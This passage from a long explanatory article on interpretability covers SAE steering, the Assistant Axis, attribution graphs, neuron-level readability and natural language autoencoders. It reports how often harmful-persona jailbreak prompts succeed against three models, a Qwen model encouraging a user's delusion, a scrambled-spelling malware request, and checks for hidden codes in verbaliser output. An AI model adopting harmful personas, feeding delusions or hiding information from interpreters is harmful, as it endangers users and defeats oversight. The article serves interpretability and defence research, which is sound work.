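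An ablation that has no effect is difficult to interpret, because feature splitting may have left the same information in other latents. If increasing a latent's activation does have the expected effect, the result is better evidence of what the latent normally does when the increase stays within the range the latent reaches on ordinary text.

### Stopping unwanted language switching

Multilingual models occasionally switch to the wrong language partway through an answer. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found latent 6159, which represents Chinese text. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered entirely in English.

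Beyond this single example, the team ran a systematic test. They collected answers that switched to Chinese and subtracted the Chinese latent's direction from the final layer's residual stream at the token just before the switch. Switching became less common, and larger subtractions reduced it further. Subtracting an irrelevant language's direction, a stronger control than subtracting a random one, had almost no effect. In all five models they examined, the Chinese latent's value before the activation rule is applied also rose gradually over the tokens leading up to the switch.

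Doing this at every token is inconvenient, so the team added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever a language's latents rose above their usual level on text in other languages. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the wrong language after training on 210,000 examples.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.22 |
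| | Russian | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| | Korean | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| | Russian | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| | Korean | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The improvement is large for Russian and Korean, but switching to Chinese fell by less than a third in the bigger model. The team's claim that the method consistently beats the alternatives isn't quite true of their own results. With 110,000 examples, reinforcement learning cut Qwen3-8B's rate of switching to Russian to 0.06%, and the penalty cut it to 0.07%. Their claim that general ability holds up is mostly right, although in the one setting for which they report benchmarks, Qwen3-8B lost about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and nearly three on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

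The same approach didn't suit endless repetition, where a model gets stuck repeating itself. The team found latents whose activation rose as the repetition continued. Amplifying them made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced the repetition in repetitive answers. But the latents also activated when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test, so training the model to suppress them might have damaged useful behaviour.

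The team used steering to produce bad examples. During reinforcement learning, they steered one answer in each group towards repetition, so the model could learn to avoid a failure it would otherwise rarely produce. In all three models tested, repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores rose by 2 to 6 points on a multilingual maths test but fell by 1 to 2 points on instruction following. An earlier attempt to steer models towards better answers had failed because steering couldn't supply correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent.

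### Holding a model to its usual character

Lu and colleagues steered models without a feature dictionary. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle, and generated 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations from answers that were fully in character and subtracted the result from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, points from playing a character towards being the usual helpful assistant.

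In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one example, a simulated user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen eventually encouraged the delusion.

Pushing constantly towards the assistant end would affect every answer, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore introduced activation capping, which acts only when the activation h falls below a threshold τ along the axis v:

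h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v. If v = (1, 0) and τ = 1, then (0.2, 1.93) becomes (1, 1.93), and (1.2, 0.2) stays as it is.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded across ordinary and in-character answers. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, at every token. They tested this on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona and then ask a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the AI sentience conversation with capping on, Qwen gave more measured answers and stopped encouraging the delusion.

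This is a good result, but it's far from a complete defence. Without capping, the persona prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold using the same measures they report, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning in these tests.

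The threshold doesn't carry over to other languages either. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used machine-translated prompts to extract the axis from Qwen3 32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, whereas two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.97. English was the only language in which the average of the model's normal activations was above the English threshold. In the other 30, capping would change the model's normal activations, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how this would affect the model's answers.

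In a test of plain steering on persona prompts in nine languages, a strong push towards the assistant end of the axis cut the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 23%. At that strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own, so the direction seems to transfer between languages better than the threshold does.

### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench tests whether steering is better than prompting at making a model talk about a given concept, such as baseball. Wu and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents to get 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten unrelated instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and scored the answers to the other five with the harmonic mean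 described above.

| Method | How it works | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 |
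| SAE latent | Adds the latent's decoder direction | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best separates the two classes | 0.098 |

Prompting did best, and its lead was much larger in the 9B model, where it scored 1.07. The difference in means, which takes a few lines of code and 144 labelled examples, also beat the SAE latents, though both scored poorly. The linear probe, another simple direction, was worse than the SAE latents at steering, even though it was one of the best methods for *detecting* concepts.

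Wu and colleagues also tried choosing a different latent for each concept, the one that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. They acknowledge that the poor results are partly due to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. A latent with the wrong label can have its usual effect and still score zero for the concept.

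Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs steer well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this claim and a new way of labelling latents. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that fired often on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and rarely on others. They discarded latents with a low output score, which is Arad and colleagues' estimate of how well a latent will steer, and kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped each latent at 20 strengths, keeping the reconstruction error.

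On several forums, the resulting scores were about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA but still below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly the same poor results as AxBench, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the choice of latents and labels. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the improvement probably isn't explained by AxBench using one strength for every latent, as Jørgensen and Hansen say it did.

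Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is not direct, because they took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Their 50 latents came from a dictionary of 131,000, so the result shows that some latents steer well, but a typical one may not.

It's also unclear how much the output score helps. Leaving it out made little difference in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, where latents chosen only by when they fired still steered surprisingly well. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents with the best activation statistics weren't the best for steering. Latents whose directions were close to that of a trained probe tended to work about equally well, which suggests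 including split latents instead of relying on the top few.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it over prompting in a product. Researchers still need interventions such as steering, because prompting Gemma to write about baseball can't show whether a latent labelled "baseball" affects the output.

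## Tracing the steps from prompt to answer

Steering can show that a latent affects a model's answer, but not what activated the latent or which other latents it worked through. An attribution graph is meant to show both for a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents and the most likely next tokens. Its arrows, called edges, show the direct effect of one node on another.

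A model that completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital. Or it may just have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

### Building the graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published the method that several groups have since re-implemented. Its core logic comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

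The method starts by replacing every MLP with a transcoder, which approximates what the MLP computes. SAEs would leave the MLPs in place, and because an MLP is nonlinear, the effect of one latent on a later one would depend on everything else active at the time.

The model with its MLPs replaced isn't accurate enough to study on its own. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model. With the transcoder in place, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure.)

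They therefore add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's and held constant. They also fix the attention patterns and layer normalisation's rescaling factors at their values for this prompt. The output now matches the original model's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the dictionary is good. A transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output.

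The only nonlinearity left is the rule that decides whether each latent is active. Everything between one latent and the next is multiplication and addition, so the effect of a source latent s on a target latent t is

A(s→t) = a_s (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder direction and e_t is the target's encoder direction. As an illustration, suppose the residual stream is only two numbers wide, and the target is a latent that promotes the token "Austin". Its encoder direction is (0.5, 0.25).

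| Source | Activation | Direction it writes | Dot product with (0.5, 0.25) | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Capital" latent | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error term | none | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 3.0, the target's value before the activation rule, ignoring any bias. Two thirds of that comes from the "Texas" latent. A sixth comes from the error term, which has no label and no incoming edges, so nobody can trace it back further.

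This example assumes that both latents are at the same token. In the Dallas prompt, the model can only recognise Texas at "Dallas" but gives its answer at "is", so attention has to move the information between them. If a head puts a weight of 0.5 on "Dallas" and copies the direction unchanged, the edge from "Texas" falls from 2.0 to 1.0. Real heads also multiply the direction by a fixed matrix, and the full edge sums every path through the heads and the residual stream that doesn't pass through another latent. With a cross-layer transcoder, the edge also includes what the source latent writes at each layer before the target.

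Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The pruning algorithm ignores the signs of the edges, scales each node's incoming edges so they sum to 1, and multiplies them along each path. The "Texas" latent supplies 0.67 of the target's input. If the target supplies 0.6 of the input to the token "Austin", this path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.4 on "Austin". The latent's total influence is the sum of its influence along all paths. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

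A person then reads the example texts for the remaining latents, labels them, and puts those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. The saved graph has supernodes for "capital", "state", "Texas" and the names of capital cities. The Texas supernode contains six latents from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas".

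To test whether the model uses this intermediate step, they swapped one state for another:

1. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found latents for California.
2. They ran the Dallas prompt normally and recorded the probability of each next token.
3. They ran it again, multiplying the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and setting the California latents to 10 times their original values (presumably those from the Oakland prompt). They made these changes in layers 16 to 21.

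| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five (at most 0.036) | 0.303 |

The paper's text and chart word the Dallas prompt slightly differently, which matters only to someone trying to reproduce the exact numbers.

A badly damaged model would be unlikely to output the capital of California, so the later layers evidently can turn a state into its capital. The swap is weaker evidence that the model normally reaches "Austin" this way, because the California latents, at ten times their usual strength, might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that usually goes straight from Dallas to Austin. A more direct test would be to suppress the Texas latents alone and measure how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

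Gemma probably gets from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, which Neuronpedia published in August 2025, describes shortcut paths in the model's graph alongside the path through Texas.

Interventions this strong are common in circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and they suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. They also point out that some successful tests are very weak evidence for the graph. If attention is held fixed, suppressing a latent is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the latents it feeds directly, because the graph's edges come from the same calculation. The useful test is whether the effects on latents further along and on the answer also match the graph.

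Hanna and colleagues ran a second test with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", for which basketball and the Spanish language had separate supernodes. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish latents to −2 times their original values at every token, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics", which is still about basketball but no longer in Spanish.

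### An open library and its first results

Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library computes a graph from a single prompt, displays it for users to label and runs interventions on its latents. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project, in collaboration with Decode Research. The library needs transcoders for every MLP in the model. The 2025 paper lists transcoder sets for Gemma 2 2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

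Gemma 2 2B needs a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, which Google's Colab service offers free, and larger models need up to 40 GB. Training new transcoders takes much more computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and that one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take more than 3,800 hours.

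Neuronpedia lets people use the library without writing code. A visitor types a prompt for Gemma 2 2B or Qwen3 4B and gets a graph whose latents already have automatic labels. The visitor can then save and share the graph. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that visitors could also steer latents from within the graph. By then, visitors had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

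The *Landscape* post pooled results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The groups reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models with less interesting behaviour than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the closed model Anthropic had studied. Goodfire traced how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be greater than 11. One latent fired only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task.

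The post also reports that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup-table latents, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These latents affect the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6 in "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the latents for the 9 gave 91, though, not the 92 that this reading predicts. But a transcoder can reproduce the model's answers to individual sums and still hide the structure that connects them.

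### How much a graph captures

Every path traced backwards from the answer ends at either a prompt token or an error term. The replacement score is the share of influence traced to prompt tokens through latents alone. The completeness score is less strict, with partial credit for the share of each important node's input that doesn't come directly from an error term.

Suppose every node in a graph gets 20% of its input from error terms. Completeness is then 0.8, however long the paths are. If it takes three such steps to get back to the prompt, the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

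Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with 10 million latents each on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer starts at error terms, and pruning loses more information. Keeping 236 nodes of a graph for an acronym gave a completeness of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes, small enough to read in one sitting, gave 0.58.

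Cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones partly because they shorten the paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer graph merged them all into latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer.

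*Landscape* found that cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones with a similar number of parameters. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error, as they had in Gemma Scope 2, but mostly didn't improve the replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shares a budget of 360 active latents per token across all layers, instead of giving each layer a fixed number. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

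Both scores count error terms that the researcher has added back, so neither measures how well the latents would do without them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for testing this by removing the error terms and comparing the model's predictions with the original's. One kind of measure can improve while the other gets worse. When the *Landscape* groups fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to predict more like the original model, the gap between the two sets of predictions (the KL divergence) shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

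A high score doesn't show that the model uses the mechanism in the graph either. Ameisen and colleagues checked this on 20 prompts by ablating every latent and measuring the effect on later ones. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, which is good enough for deciding what to test next. They then made the same change in the original model and in the version with transcoders and error terms. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Long chains in a graph therefore need more checking than short ones.

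### What the graphs leave out

Error terms are the biggest problem on unusual text, which is rarest in the transcoders' training data. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. This is a serious limitation for studying jailbreaks. Arora and colleagues avoid the need for transcoders by building circuits from MLP neurons.

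Fixed attention causes a different kind of failure, in which the graph looks fine but leaves out why the model attended to a particular token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurs earlier. It doesn't show that attention went to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when the model picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model determined that 1945 was right. In the Dallas example, the graph can show that information about Texas moved to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas" to get it.

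The graphs also contain only active latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer, and known names suppress these latents. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would therefore omit them. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

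Each graph records one run on one prompt, so a graph for 36+59 doesn't show how the model adds numbers in general. Graphs are hard to compare because the same step can involve different latents on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made this worse, since their latents were more specific.

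Grouping latents by hand gets around this, but it takes time and relies heavily on judgement. For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three latents that responded to "Digital" in different contexts, because only the initial D mattered. The differences between those latents might matter on another prompt. They also tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work, though someone still has to decide whether the groups make sense. Anyone publishing a graph should therefore list the latents in each supernode so that others can try grouping them differently.

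### Dictionaries for attention

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has extended the graphs to attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, a replacement for a model's attention layers. An ordinary attention head can carry several unrelated kinds of information, and one kind can be spread over several heads. Lorsa uses many more heads, each writing along a single direction, and only a few are active at each token. A Lorsa head is therefore much like an SAE latent, except that its activation depends on what it collects from other tokens.

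The team's Llama Scope 2 combines these heads with transcoders. Despite the name, the version on Neuronpedia is for Qwen3-1.7B. Its attention dictionaries have about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active at a time. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that visitors could use them to generate graphs, including one for the Dallas prompt.

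These graphs can also show why a head attended to a particular token. A head's query and key are each roughly a sum of contributions from latents, so the attention score splits into one term for each pair of a query latent and a key latent. With 100 active latents on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a display that lists only the largest terms. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the list would ideally pair a latent for "Aunt" at the final token with a latent for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally".

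This addresses the most misleading gap in the original graphs, at least for one small model. It probably adds to the error terms, though, because the attention dictionaries won't reproduce the attention layers perfectly. Neuronpedia's page doesn't list replacement or completeness scores, so it's unclear how much of the model's computation the new graphs capture. Each graph still covers only one prompt, and its latents need grouping.

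### Models with few connections

OpenAI has tried training a model that is easier to trace. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates are arbitrary in an ordinary model, but rotating the stream in a sparse model would fill in the zeros, so there is some reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

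A researcher can then follow the connections in the weights themselves. This requires no transcoder, so there is no reconstruction error, and the connections are the same for every prompt. But someone has to train the model this way from the start, and the restriction reduces what a model of a given size can do. The circuits are also specific to the sparse model, and Gemma or Qwen may do the same task differently.

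OpenAI's model writes only Python. In April 2026, Neuronpedia released a viewer for the model's MLPs, though Lin and colleagues warn that the viewer has not been fully validated. Some of the model's neurons respond to more than one thing. One takes negative values for Python's "sorted" function and positive values for the keyword "for", so the viewer has to label each sign separately. Two outside researchers, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, are studying the same model one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, find the texts on which the model's predictions change most, and try to write a short rule that predicts when that weight matters.

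## Reading a model without a feature dictionary

OpenAI trained a special model so that people could read its individual neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that people can already read the neurons of ordinary models without a dictionary. Two other methods from 2026 also need no dictionary. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, and the Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. All three methods work on open models.

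### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which came out on 15 October, argues that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. Cammarata helped to spread the view he now rejects. He also started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length on his blog, thezvi.

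Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a pointed shape, though researchers had long taken it as proof that neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

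He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses. He decoded the strings and found that they were "pr" words too. Under superposition, a neuron would instead represent unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

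Cammarata backs this up with two audits.

| Model | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron "poles" | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The word "poles" matters here. In newer models such as Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream x:

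SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. These two signs are the neuron's poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, though the two jobs could be unrelated.

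Press reports compare these results with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata managed to interpret in 2023, which makes the progress look greater than it was. The 2023 project scored how well GPT-4's description of a neuron predicted its activity, while the new audits test whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron with a single meaning that GPT-4 described badly would fail the old test but pass the new one. Mowshowitz also warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% figure is only about 4 points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

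### Testing the descriptions

An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a better test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts what the neuron does on text the description's author hasn't seen. Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire ran tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, reports the results.

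To test how many activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, it would have risen to 2.058, increasing perplexity by about 6%. This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE latents. It also means that someone who understood only the strong activations would understand most of what the MLPs contribute on ordinary text. But an average over ordinary text could hide much larger damage on rare inputs.

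Next they traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used them, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways.

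**Detection.** A judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text. As with catalogue labels, a vague description such as "American states" can then score well even if the neuron fires only on Colorado. High accuracy can also coexist with many false alarms on ordinary text, where strong activations are rare.

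In the simulation test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, within the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers replaced the neuron with these estimates and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by removing it. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired within that range. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and the best possible repair within that range lowers it to 2.002. The repairable damage is 0.008, and the estimates repair 73% of that, or about 0.0058, which is only 58% of the full damage. Simulation is still the most informative of the three tests because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

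**Writing new inputs.** Given only descriptions of neurons, a model wrote text that made them fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, but it can't rule out other causes.

### The dispute over "one meaning"

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" wouldn't predict that it fires on "do it yourself", even though there is a historical path from one to the other.

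Tigges and colleagues concede that the answer can depend on what counts as one concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They respond by counting computational roles instead of meanings, so two kinds of text belong together if the model processes them through the same connections. This standard is better because other people can measure it, but it still involves a choice, since the number of modes depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one.

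Nanda also objects that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they understand all of it. Goodfire has less of an answer to this objection. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Accurate descriptions of each neuron wouldn't reveal the plan.

Cammarata responds by proposing to describe the whole network. He compares this to solving a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece limits what can go next to it, and expects it to work better than searching for a vague concept such as "deception". He calls the most ambitious version of the claim highly speculative. The companion study doesn't settle the matter either, because its descriptions fit strong activations much better than weak ones, and a rare combination of neurons would barely affect its averages.

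Reactions to the essay were divided. Dean Ball wrote that its release may have been "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". But he also wrote, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. Others wanted more evidence from very large models. Cammarata says he found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters or close to it, but the detailed tests are on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

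Goodfire also has a financial interest in the results. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) covers a February funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion and will help pay for the next version of its product. Investors are betting that people will be able to understand and edit models, and the essay says this is easier than expected. The companion study's five authors all work at Goodfire, so it would be good to see someone outside the company repeat the detection and simulation tests. The financial interest isn't a reason to dismiss the results, particularly since Arora and colleagues had already reported that neurons are sparse.

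### Neuron atlases

Outsiders can start with the neuron atlas that Goodfire put online with the study. An earlier example is Neuronpedia, which started as a neuron atlas and took some of its data from Neuroscope, Nanda's collection of texts that activate neurons. On 9 November 2026, the day before Goodfire's study, Neuronpedia announced a large new set of neuron pages with 1.3 million community explanations, which cover at most about 15% of its 8.6 million neurons. The *Neuron Persona Library* instead sorts neurons by how a model answers "Who are you?" when someone raises or lowers one neuron's activation.

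A clear advantage of an atlas entry over a dictionary entry is that its number refers to part of the model. Neuron 500 in layer 20 is the same neuron for everyone who downloads the weights, whereas two dictionaries trained from different random seeds may share few latents. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a dictionary staying online. The tests from the section on catalogue labels work just as well on neurons, as long as the user tests positive and negative activations separately.

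Neurons are a good choice when studying what an MLP computes, or when no good transcoder exists for the model. They are less useful for showing what the residual stream holds at some point, because many MLPs and attention heads have written to it by then.

### Activations in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes as much of the content of one activation as it can in a few paragraphs of English, whereas a label describes one latent or neuron across many texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

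The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. The researchers get around this by training two copies of the model together. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* has to turn that text back into the activation. If h is the original activation and z is the text, the pair tries to minimise

‖h − AR(z)‖²

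where AR is the reconstructor. This is an SAE's reconstruction error, with a piece of English in place of the list of latents. Training goes like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes a short summary of what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one.
2. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. At this stage the pair explains about 30% to 40% of the variance.
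3. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each new activation. The reconstructor turns each into a vector, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.
4. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to do better with the descriptions it receives.

The finished NLAs for Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Some early runs without the first two steps produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished versions for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

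They also edited a description to try to change what the model wrote. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines were garbled.

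### What NLAs found in audits

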